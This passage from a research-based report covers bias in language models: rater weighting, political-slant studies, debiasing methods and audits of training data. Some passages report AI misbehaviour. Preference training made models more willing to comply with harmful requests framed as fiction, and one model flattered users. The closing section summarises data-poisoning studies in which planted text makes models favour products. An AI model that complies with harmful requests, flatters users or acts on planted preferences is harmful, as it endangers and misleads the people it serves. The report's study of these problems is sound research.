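A weak penalty exaggerates the majority's preference, while a strong one keeps the probabilities close to the earlier model's. In the top left cell, A remains the less common answer although most raters prefer it. The model would match the raters at every split only if it started with equal probabilities and β were 1. Xiao and colleagues note that no pretrained model starts with equal probabilities.

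They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the minority's answer all but disappears. When they had Llama 2 7B write two answers to the same request, it usually gave one of them nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Length may be the reason, since an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token. A long answer can therefore be very improbable word for word even if the model often expresses the same opinion in other words, so comparing two texts may overstate how strongly the model favors one opinion.

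Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus of −ln π(y) for each answer y, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. The best solution is then proportional to e^r, which gives exactly 70–30 from any starting point. The plain version of this method raised the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model above 2,300, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. The method gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, and almost all of these strings are gibberish. Their working version applies the bonus only to answers that are plausible under the earlier model.

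This reduced the average divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller model. The remaining mismatch is still large. A model that is certain of an answer the reward model would choose only 21% of the time has a divergence of 1.57. Matching the raters makes sense for matters of taste, but if 30% of raters get a fact wrong, the model should not repeat the error 30% of the time.

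### Weighting the raters

The 70% in the example may hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose one group, with three quarters of the raters, prefers A 90% of the time, and the other prefers A 10% of the time. The average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single reward model learns this kind of average, weighted by each group's share of the judgements. The paper's lower bound on the reward model's error for a group rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive.

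Tripling the weight of the smaller group's judgements makes the two groups count equally. The average becomes 50%, so the reward model gives A and B the same score, which is equally wrong for both groups. The smaller group's average loss falls from 1.12 to 0.69, and the larger group's rises from 0.44 to 0.69.

Equal scores also leave the language model unchanged, so if it gave A 80% of the time before preference training, it still does. With β at 1, reaching an even split would require multiplying the smaller group's weight by 21, because its judgements would have to cancel the earlier model's lean as well as the other group's preference. With β at 0.1, a factor of 3.6 would be enough, but the result would be extremely sensitive to the weight. A factor of 3 would leave A at 80%, and a factor of 5 would reduce it to 6%. A developer therefore can't choose rater weights sensibly without knowing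 β and the model's starting point.

Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters and measured the effect of making one group smaller than the other. With equal groups, the reward model predicted this group's choices with 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49%, about chance, at a ratio of 2 to 1, and was 42% at 10 to 1. The sharp drop at 2 to 1 is unsurprising because accuracy depends only on which answer in a pair scores higher. When the groups disagree and the larger group's preferred answer scores even slightly higher, the prediction for the smaller group is wrong.

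### Training for the worst-served raters

MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group and then trains one language model to serve the least satisfied group. It doesn't need group labels:

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the judgements of its own raters, and repeat until the assignments settle.
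3. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score.
4. Update the language model to raise that score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier version, and return to step 3.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can satisfy both preferences, so the task is easier than a political dispute in which any answer will disappoint someone.

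The larger test used Tulu 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu 2. The table shows the win rates averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups at 10 to 1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, groups at 1 to 1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
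| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Balancing the groups accounts for nearly two thirds of the smaller group's gain. Similarly, balanced sampling did nearly as well as group DRO on most classification tasks. The MaxMin-RLHF test had only 50 requests, so any single win rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the method's extra benefit over balancing is uncertain.

Group Robust Preference Optimization applies the update rule of group DRO to DPO. It increases the weight of groups with higher losses and adjusts for the size of each group. Ramesh and colleagues compared it with fixed weights that compensate for group size. On synthetic data, the fixed weights helped when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equally large but one was harder to learn, the fixed weights were all the same, so they had no effect.

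They also tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma 2B, a small Google model. The prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each. Over five random seeds, the method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps in loss. It raised the weights of the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order above. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting by size alone would have lowered its weight.

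In this experiment, however, the preferred answer in every pair was the country's most popular survey option, whether 95% of respondents had chosen it or 40%. A model trained this way can treat countries fairly and still lose minority opinions within each one.

### Evidence of slant from preference data

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was the first large comparison of language models with opinion polls. It put 1,498 questions from Pew Research surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the probabilities the models gave each answer with the responses of 60 groups of Americans. On its similarity scale, a score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

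The base models were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, which fits the published demographics of the raters for InstructGPT, one of OpenAI's early tuned models. AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models, so tuning does not always produce this shift.

Tuning moved OpenAI's model further from both conservatives and liberals, but more so from conservatives. The base model, davinci, had a similarity of 0.773 with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals, compared with 0.683 and 0.721 for the tuned model, text-davinci-003. One cause is that the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people in every group disagree with one another. Santurkar and colleagues found that it matched the most common views of liberals and moderates better than the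 actual spread of their views, which is the pattern that preference collapse would produce in a poll.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, and scored the statements with each model. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The largest model had the strongest lean, but the models also differed in their training data.

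To test whether the raters' opinions were responsible, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three sizes of Pythia and four datasets of facts, from which they removed the little political content they found. The new models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset. The lean varied by topic, and both sets of reward models scored left-leaning statements higher on labour unions and renewable energy but right-leaning ones higher on taxation.

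Style could explain part of this, for example if false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negations. A simple model that uses only short word sequences showed a similar lean on one of the four datasets but no clear pattern on the others. The models may also already link truth with certain political views, and training on facts may strengthen the link, a possibility Fulay mentions in *Identifying Political Bias in AI* (Communications of the ACM). If so, the slant comes from pretraining, and balancing the raters would not remove it. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive test statements for one side. Some of the test statements involve matters of fact, on which a truthful model would not necessarily score both sides equally.

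### Does pretraining or post-training fix the bias?

Researchers disagree about how much post-training can change. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, argue that it mostly adjusts tendencies the model acquired in pretraining. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two general-purpose sets of example answers, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment with a "90% survival rate" appeals more than one with a "10% mortality rate".

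Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when members of a group resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028, and random groups averaged 0.014. Even 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base still differed a lot. When the researchers compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the fine-tuning data also had a statistically significant effect. They found the same pattern in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by others.

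This side of the dispute fits the findings that the opinions of base models already resemble their pretraining text and that stereotype scores barely change in post-training.

The other side points to *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), which gave three political orientation tests to base models and chatbots, ten times each. The base models scored close to the centre and the chatbots, on average, to the left of it. Rozado also tested LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models fine-tuned at low cost on text slanted in opposite directions. Both gave answers consistent with their names, though RightwingGPT used phrases typical of Republicans in Congress only slightly more often than phrases typical of Democrats.

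In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used preference data for the same purpose. They selected posts from Truth Social for a right-leaning model and from left-leaning Reddit forums for a left-leaning one. A larger model then wrote a request inspired by each post, an answer from the desired side and an answer from the other. The desired side's answer was always the preferred one, which in effect gave raters from that side all of the weight. DPO on these pairs tilted Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in the intended directions, even though it adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

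A neutral score before fine-tuning doesn't show that pretraining left no tendency behind. Base models often answer political orientation tests incoherently, and random answers average out near the centre. But on Rozado's other three measures, which covered word choice, policy recommendations and sentiment toward public figures, base models leaned mildly left. Itzhak and colleagues found that a base model can score near zero on a bias that appears clearly after fine-tuning. On one measure of how far prior beliefs distort logical judgements, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, the bias kept the same direction in most versions of each model.

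The two sides also used different kinds of data. Itzhak and colleagues compared two ordinary datasets that weren't designed to produce or remove a particular bias, while Rozado, like Agiza and colleagues, used data that all pointed one way. Pretraining could explain most of the differences between ordinary models even if a slanted dataset can override its effects on the topics that dataset covers. The formula for preference training predicts this, since the earlier model's odds persist unless the scores are lopsided or β is small.

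The cross-tuning experiment also did not measure political slant, and its two base models differ in design as well as in training text. For a direct test, researchers would need to take base models trained on politically different corpora, fine-tune each on the same left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral examples, and compare the essays the models write. They would also need to check whether the original slant returns on topics missing from the fine-tuning data.

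### Changing the labels or the objective

Two methods from 2026 try to reduce slant without reweighting text or judgements. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) labelled each training prompt with a description of the standard behind the answer. They generated articles in four styles, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them with the style named in the prompt. At test time they used the label "UNBIASED", which had never appeared in training.

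The test used pairs of requests for opposing sides, taken from Anthropic's public set. The labelled model treated both sides evenly in 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Llama scored 82.0% before any of this training, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore recovered just under half of the even-handedness lost in training on the slanted articles.

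Without labels, a mixture of progressive and conservative articles can be balanced overall and still teach a model to take one side in some answers and the other side in the rest. Labels separate the styles into different contexts, so the model does not have to blend them, but it has to extrapolate when given a new label. Harris and colleagues treat the results as only directional because the grader and the model that wrote the articles are both versions of Claude.

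*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the objective instead. It measures two kinds of consistency between requests on matched topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. Sentiment consistency is high when the model uses similar rhetoric for both, and helpfulness consistency is high when it answers both substantially. A model could do well on the first by hedging about everything, or on the second by writing propaganda for any side that requests it, so the method rewards both kinds of consistency.

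For each sentiment topic, the researchers generate one left-leaning and one right-leaning reference answer. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, places the new answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and an answer at the midpoint gets the highest reward. The researchers multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but empty answer gets no reward. On a separate set of prompts, they reward only direct help. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, sentiment consistency in Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%.

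The model was trained on much the same criteria as the test, so its score was likely to rise. Anthropic's paired requests provide better evidence because their wording is quite different, and the score on them rose from 82% to 98%. The training also reduced the differences in how much the model implicitly valued the lives of different racial groups, although no training prompt targeted that.

Someone still has to choose the target. If the reference answers are lopsided, their midpoint is too, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the model would inherit the error. The midpoint between two partisan answers is also not always the most accurate answer. Phan and colleagues used mostly American topics and tested only single exchanges.

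### Even-handedness in commercial models

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in 2025. OpenAI's test scores each answer separately for five kinds of biased writing, while Anthropic's compares answers to paired requests from opposing political sides. Scoring answers separately can miss unequal treatment, because a cautious reply to one side and an enthusiastic reply to the other may each look acceptable alone.

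Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired requests and their own two tests on several commercial and open models, and used GPT-5.5 as the judge for the consistency scores.

| Model | Anthropic's paired requests | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
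| Qwen3-14B | 82% | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 98% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

GPT-5.5 gave comparable help to both sides in 90% of pairs, but its sentiment consistency was only 38%. It responded to a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms under ten headings, but when asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", gave a shorter list and attributed most of the harm to extremists or particular governments. The scores depend on the judge, but Phan and colleagues found that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

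They also tested the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes as part of Claude's system prompt, the text that precedes each conversation. In Claude models, these instructions raised sentiment consistency but lowered helpfulness consistency by about as much.

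## How developers and outsiders can audit the weights

A low score for even-handedness shows that a model has a problem, but not which training data caused it. To find the cause, a developer needs a record of the weights and a way to test what happens when they change. An audit can proceed in this order:

1. Record how much weight each class of data had at every stage.
2. Choose the bias measures and their acceptable ranges before training.
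3. Train small proxy models at several weightings, with several random seeds for each.
4. If a class of data looks responsible for a problem, retrain from a checkpoint with that class altered.
5. Repeat the bias tests after post-training, with the system prompt held fixed.

### Recording the weights

The effective weight of a class is the number of its tokens that the model processed in training, multiplied by their average loss weight. The record should also include what the filters removed, as in this hypothetical run of 1,000 billion tokens (all amounts in billions).

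| Class | Collected | Left after filters | Seen in training | Loss weight | Share of effective weight | Weight per token collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 2,000 | 400 | 800 | 1 | 77% | 0.4 |
| Forum posts | 200 | 50 | 100 | 1 | 9.6% | 0.5 |
| News | 100 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 5.8% | 0.6 |
| Encyclopaedia | 10 | 10 | 40 | 2 | 7.7% | 8 |

The last column shows that an encyclopaedia token counted 20 times as much as a web-page token. The ratio would be only 4 if the record started from the filtered text, as GPT-3's published table does.

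A record of the training weights needs rows for classes of text, such as a dialect or a political view, as well as for sources, because one class can be spread over all the sources. The developer can estimate each class's share by running a classifier on a random sample, though the classifier's errors then enter the record. The record also has to count repeated text. The mixture for OLMo 3 deliberately contains more copies of documents that scored as higher quality, so a list of unique documents would give the wrong weights. If the mixture changes during training, a single average doesn't show when the model saw each class. Chen, Miao and colleagues describe such a mixture as a schedule, with one set of weights per stage.

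Post-training data needs a separate record. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the number of prompts from each source for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The percentages below are approximate and based on totals of 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 260,000 preference pairs.

| Source of prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with chatbots) | 302,406 (14%) | 30,248 (12%) |
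| Python algorithms | 186,345 (9%) | 24,096 (9%) |
| Science questions | 99,268 (5%) | 26,134 (10%) |
| Tool use | 227,579 (11%) | none |

Science has twice the share in preference training that it has in fine-tuning, and tool use appears only in fine-tuning. These shares are based on prompt counts, so a source with long answers has more weight than its percentage. For preference data, the record should also include who the raters were and the strength of the penalty β, since the same rater weights can have very different effects at different values of β.

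What a model can learn from human feedback also depends on the pairs of answers that raters compare. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair have the same political slant, reweighting the raters will not teach the model a different one.

### Choosing the measures in advance

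The revised CrowS-Pairs covers ten types of bias and StereoSet covers four. If a new mixture changed nothing and the 14 scores varied independently, there would be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) that at least one would look significant at the 5% level. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can usually find one that improved. Testing each score at 0.05/14, or about 0.4%, brings the overall risk of a false alarm back to 5%, but each comparison then needs more training runs.

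Choosing a few measures beforehand takes less work. For example, a developer might require that a new mixture raise the StereoSet score by no more than 1 point and lower worst-group accuracy by no more than 2 points, with a similar limit on the loss of general ability. Some limits will be too narrow to check with the number of runs the developer can do.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer compares two weightings, with n training runs for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the 5% significance level, the number of runs per weighting is roughly

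n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For StereoSet, σ in the seed experiments by Yahia and colleagues also happened to be 0.84 points. A 1-point difference therefore needs 2 × 7.84 × 0.71 / 1, or about 11 or 12 runs per weighting.

| Score | σ | Difference to detect | Runs per weighting |
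|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.84 | 1 point | 11 or 12 |
| StereoSet | 0.84 | 3 points | 2 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 1.21 | 1 point | 23 |
| CrowS-Pairs, physical appearance only | about 6.3 | 3 points | about 70 |

(The 6.3 is an estimate from the 19.4-point range across ten seeds, since ten draws from a bell curve typically span about 3.1 standard deviations.)

The formula is too optimistic when there are very few runs, because it assumes the developer already knows σ. With two runs per weighting and σ estimated from those runs, a standard t-test would detect a 3-point difference only about half the time. Three runs per weighting would raise this to about 90%. The values of σ may also differ for models of other sizes.

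Testing a bigger change of weight than the one planned can save runs, since doubling the effect cuts the number of runs needed to a quarter. But effects don't always grow in proportion to the weight, as the nurse example showed. Auditors can also save runs by spreading them over many mixtures and fitting a curve. For Olmix, Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the number of proxy runs needed grows in proportion to the number of classes, and they settled on 3(m + 1) runs for m classes, or 75 runs for 24 topics. That was enough to predict performance, but noisier bias scores may well need more.

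### When small models predict large ones

Testing weights on small models is useful only if large models respond to them in a similar way. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how well small models predict which data recipe is best for a larger one. They trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. (Yahia and colleagues later tested the largest of these models for stereotypes.) For each of the 300 possible pairs of recipes, Magnusson's team checked whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters.

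Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests, whereas guessing would give 50%. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, but none beat ranking the recipes at one size with the same amount of computation.

Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the computation that other tests needed. SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, was hard to predict at every model size. Tests were predictable when scores differed widely between recipes and varied little between seeds.

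The choice of score also mattered. A small model may get a hard question wrong under every recipe, yet give the correct answer more probability under some recipes than others. When Magnusson and colleagues used this probability in the small models instead of accuracy, predictions for two coding tests rose from chance level to about 80% correct. An audit of stereotypes could likewise measure the average difference in log probability between the two sentences in each pair, instead of counting how often one is more probable.

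DataDecide did not test for bias, and stereotype scores look hard to predict from small models, because chance may account for about half of their variance across the 25 recipes. If the chance variation and the true differences both follow a bell curve, a single run per recipe would put only about 76% of the pairs of recipes in the right order on CrowS-Pairs, and 74% on StereoSet, even if small and large models had the same underlying order of recipes. Averaging several runs with different random seeds would help. Whether the underlying order is the same is unknown, but researchers could find out without training any new models, because all the DataDecide models are public.

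Ranking data recipes at one model size also cannot reveal crossovers, where one recipe is better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues saw the trends cross frequently, though they found it hard to separate true crossovers from noise. This matters for bias because the pronoun edits in Pythia affected the larger models more. The DataDecide models stop at 1 billion parameters and were all trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so they provide little evidence about the largest models.

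### Influence functions

Proxy runs can show that a class of data matters, but only if the developer thought to vary its weight. Data attribution starts with a behaviour and estimates which training documents contributed to it. *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024) explains that the standard definition of a document's influence is the change that results from retraining the model without it. Retraining once for each of a billion documents is infeasible, so researchers use influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on an analysis.

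*Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the method as attaching an adjustable weight to the loss on one training example. The example's influence is how fast the result changes as that weight changes.

In the nurse example, 86 openings continue with "she" and 14 with "he". If one of the "he" texts has weight w and all the other texts have weight 1, a well-fitted model gives "she" a probability of 86/(99 + w). At w = 1 this is 86%, and it is falling at a rate of 0.86 percentage points per unit of weight. The influence function extrapolates from that rate, so it is accurate only for small changes in weight. It predicts that removing the text would raise the probability to 86.86%, and the true figure is 86.87%. For raising w to 50, it predicts 44%, but the true figure is 58%.

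For a language model, the estimate is

influence = g_test · H⁻¹ g_doc

Here g_doc and g_test are the gradients of the loss on a training document and on a test answer. H describes the curvature, or how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. A positive result means that more weight on the document would make the test answer more probable. To audit a stereotype, an auditor could use the stereotyped sentence in a pair as the test answer.

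H has a row and a column for every parameter, so with billions of parameters researchers can only approximate it. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists the known faults of estimates for single documents. The estimates ignore interactions between documents, behave inconsistently from task to task, and can change with the choice of approximation.

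### Tracing OLMo 3's abilities

Matlin and colleagues, a team led from Georgia Tech, reduced the noise by averaging over many documents. They used OLMo 3 because the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its training text. Classifiers sorted the corpus's web pages and scanned documents into 24 topics (such as literature or software) and 24 formats (such as question-and-answer forum or documentation), which gives 576 categories. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in total, and estimated each category's average influence on four tests.

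The pattern of influence across the 576 categories was different for SocialIQA than for the other three tests, with correlations of at most 0.22. Those three, a science reasoning test and two sets of knowledge questions on science and social science, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Literature had a positive influence on SocialIQA and a negative influence on the other three. The most influential category combined the topic of literature with the customer-support format. Documents in that category average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue, according to *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), the study's project page.

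To check these estimates, the researchers made the model unlearn selected documents by training it to predict them worse. The table shows, for each topic, how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the most influential documents than when it unlearned random ones.

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy (median, percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
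| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 |

Only the SocialIQA result is convincing. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents did slightly more damage than forgetting the supposedly influential ones. Developers can therefore use an influence map to choose which data to test, but should not set the weights from it alone. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026) also warns against concluding that adding literature will improve social reasoning.

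The map also shows only influence per document, because the researchers sampled the categories equally even though the largest is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. To estimate how much a whole category contributed, an auditor would have to multiply that influence by the number of the category's documents the model saw, which requires the record from the first step. The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end processors. Nobody has yet run the analysis with stereotype tests in place of SocialIQA, though the method would allow it.

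### Confirming a cause by retraining

Stronger evidence comes from retraining from a checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with edited pronouns. To test a weight this way, the developer would repeat the same stretch of training but sample the suspected class more or less often. Developers can do this only if they saved the checkpoint's parameters, the text in its original order, and the state of the optimizer (the running averages it carries from one training step to the next).

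The comparison also needs several replays on the unaltered data, since even identical replays differ slightly. If the behaviour changes by more than this variation, the class is a cause. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that it need not be the only cause, and that the behaviour need not disappear.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

For preference data, a developer can look for problems before training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, using OLMo 3's public preference data. The method is as follows:

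1. Fine-tune a model on example answers, but stop before preference training.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept, such as refusing a request.
3. Run both answers in every preference pair through the model, and record which features are more active for the preferred answer.
4. Group related features, and predict that preference training will strengthen those that the preferred answers favour.

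Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and measured the changes. For features across the whole dataset, the predictions explained 90% of the variance. For behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt, they explained only 58%, partly because such prompts often made up about 0.1% of the data.

The first figure is impressive, but the test prompts came from the preference dataset itself, so the model might change in other ways on other prompts. The same autoencoder also produced the predictions and measured the results, so both would miss any concept it had no feature for.

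The most serious finding was that preference training made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The researchers traced this to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the other refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes many of these requests as framed as fiction. A finding more relevant to measuring bias was that scores on standard tests of sycophancy (flattery of the user) hardly changed, even though the trained model praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics. A stereotype could in principle also grow on one topic while the overall score stayed level.

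Finding the cause was easier than fixing it. The researchers tried filtering out the responsible data, and they tried reward shaping, which replaces the reward r with r − λs, where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted behaviour and λ sets the size of the penalty. Reward shaping worked fairly consistently for harmful requests, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But of four behaviours tied to particular prompts, only one, inventing web links on sensitive subjects, fell by a statistically reliable amount. A tendency towards one odd kind of fan fiction persisted even after the researchers filtered the preference data for it. They found many more examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, which an audit of the preference data alone would have missed.

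Goodfire had earlier used a simpler detector on OLMo 2 7B. Removing the preference pairs it flagged cut compliance with certain harmful requests by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs cut it by 78%. The larger drop from swapping suggests that many of the pairs were mislabeled.

Some behaviours may not come from any small set of training examples. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on narrow slices of data, such as coding examples only. The resulting models still showed many general habits of the fully fine-tuned model. The researchers' best guess is that almost any fine-tuning shifts the model into an assistant-like mode that already includes these habits, with refusal as the main exception. This might also explain why supervised fine-tuning gave OLMo 3's stories so many more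 female characters with no obvious cause in the data, though neither group of researchers tested that. If so, reweighting the fine-tuning data would do little to change the number of female characters.

Both the tracing and the prediction work depended on unusually open models. Ai2 (2026) explains that the Goodfire team needed the individual preferred and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. For closed models, only the developers have these materials.

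### Rechecking after post-training

After post-training, the developer repeats the tests chosen in the second step. The test conditions have to stay the same, including the question format, the temperature and above all the system prompt.

Suppose a model treats both political sides evenly in 70% of paired requests after supervised fine-tuning, with no system prompt. After preference training, it scores 74% without a prompt and 85% with the developer's usual one. Preference training therefore added 4 points and the prompt added 11. Anyone who uses the model with a different prompt may not get those 11 points. The developer would also be wrong to credit the new preference data with all 15 points and reuse the same data weights on that basis.

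The recheck should include topics that are rare in the overall tests but prominent in the post-training data, because the flattery about physics appeared so narrowly.

### Estimating a mixture from the tokenizer

Outsiders usually have no record of the weights, but they can learn something about them from a published tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Most developers build one by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. This produces an ordered list of merges, and the order depends on the text the developer used.

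Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, infer the mixture from this list of merges. They count how often each pair occurs in sample text for each class. Every merge then gives an inequality, because the chosen pair must have been at least as frequent in the mixture as any other pair available at that point.

For example, suppose English makes up a share a of a mixture and computer code makes up the rest. The pair "th" makes up 3% of pairs in English and 1% in code, and a double space makes up 0.5% in English and 6% in code. If the double space was merged first, then 0.5a + 6(1 − a) must be at least 3a + (1 − a), so a is at most 67%. Suppose the next merge was "th", ahead of a pair of brackets that makes up 4% of pairs in code and none in English. Then 3a + (1 − a) is at least 4(1 − a), so a is at least 50%. Thousands of merges narrow the range much further. Because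 sample text never matches the original exactly, Hayase and colleagues look for the shares that violate the inequalities least.

On test tokenizers built from known mixtures, the method's estimates had squared errors roughly a hundred to a million times smaller than those of random guesses. The method worked best for estimating the mix of languages and less well for sources of English text, which have more similar letter patterns. For published tokenizers, it estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code.

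These estimates describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. A developer can train a tokenizer on a small sample with its own balance of languages, or reuse someone else's, as Meta did when it extended GPT-3.5's tokenizer for Llama 3. The method also needs sample text for every category it estimates. It therefore gives good evidence of which languages a developer had in mind, but is probably useless for detecting political slant, since left- and right-leaning articles use much the same letter pairs.

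### Estimating a mixture from the model's output

*Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) proposes estimating a model's training data mixture from text the model generates. If a base model reproduces the distribution of its training text, the share of code in a large sample of its output should be close to the share in its training data.

A classifier has to label the output, and the measured shares need correcting for its errors. Suppose it recognises 90% of code and mislabels 5% of everything else as code. If it labels 22% of the output as code, the true share of code, x, satisfies 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) = 0.22, which gives 20%. Experiments so far are preliminary. Post-training also changes what a model writes, so the approach suits base models much better than chatbots, but most companies release only the chatbot.

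### Proofs of training data

A developer could instead prove its claims without publishing the data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how. The developer gives a trusted verifier a transcript of the training run containing the data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier repeats the training between some of the checkpoints and checks that the resulting parameters match. Small differences are acceptable, since computers rarely repeat a large run exactly.

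Another check needs less compute. A model temporarily fits text unusually well when it has just been trained on it, so if a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the text listed just before it in the transcript, the transcript is probably false. The developer also has to commit to a random seed in advance, so that it cannot search for a favorable data order.

Such a proof could confirm the effective weights in a developer's record, which no other outside method can do. It detects large false claims more reliably than small ones. If a verifier repeats 50 randomly chosen stretches of a run divided into 1,000, they have about a 7% chance of missing a false claim that affects 50 stretches, but a 95% chance of missing one that affects a single stretch. The verifier also needs access to confidential data and enough computing power to repeat 5% of the run.

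### Small amounts of planted text

Even a complete and truthful record can miss an important cause of bias. In data poisoning, someone plants text in training data to change a model's behaviour. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, found that planting text in 0.1% of the pretraining data could make models favour particular products or claims, and that the effect survived post-training. For a different kind of attack, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. The share needed can therefore be far smaller in a large run.

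In the record for the hypothetical run above, 0.1% is a billion tokens. The table would look the same if those tokens were among the web pages. A finer breakdown by topic might reveal them, just as state-coordinated articles stand out among Chinese documents about party plenums, but only if the auditor chose the right topic. Testing the model's preferences among products, companies and politicians can reveal an effect that the weights do not, but the auditor again has to know what to test.

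## What laws and government buyers ask developers to disclose

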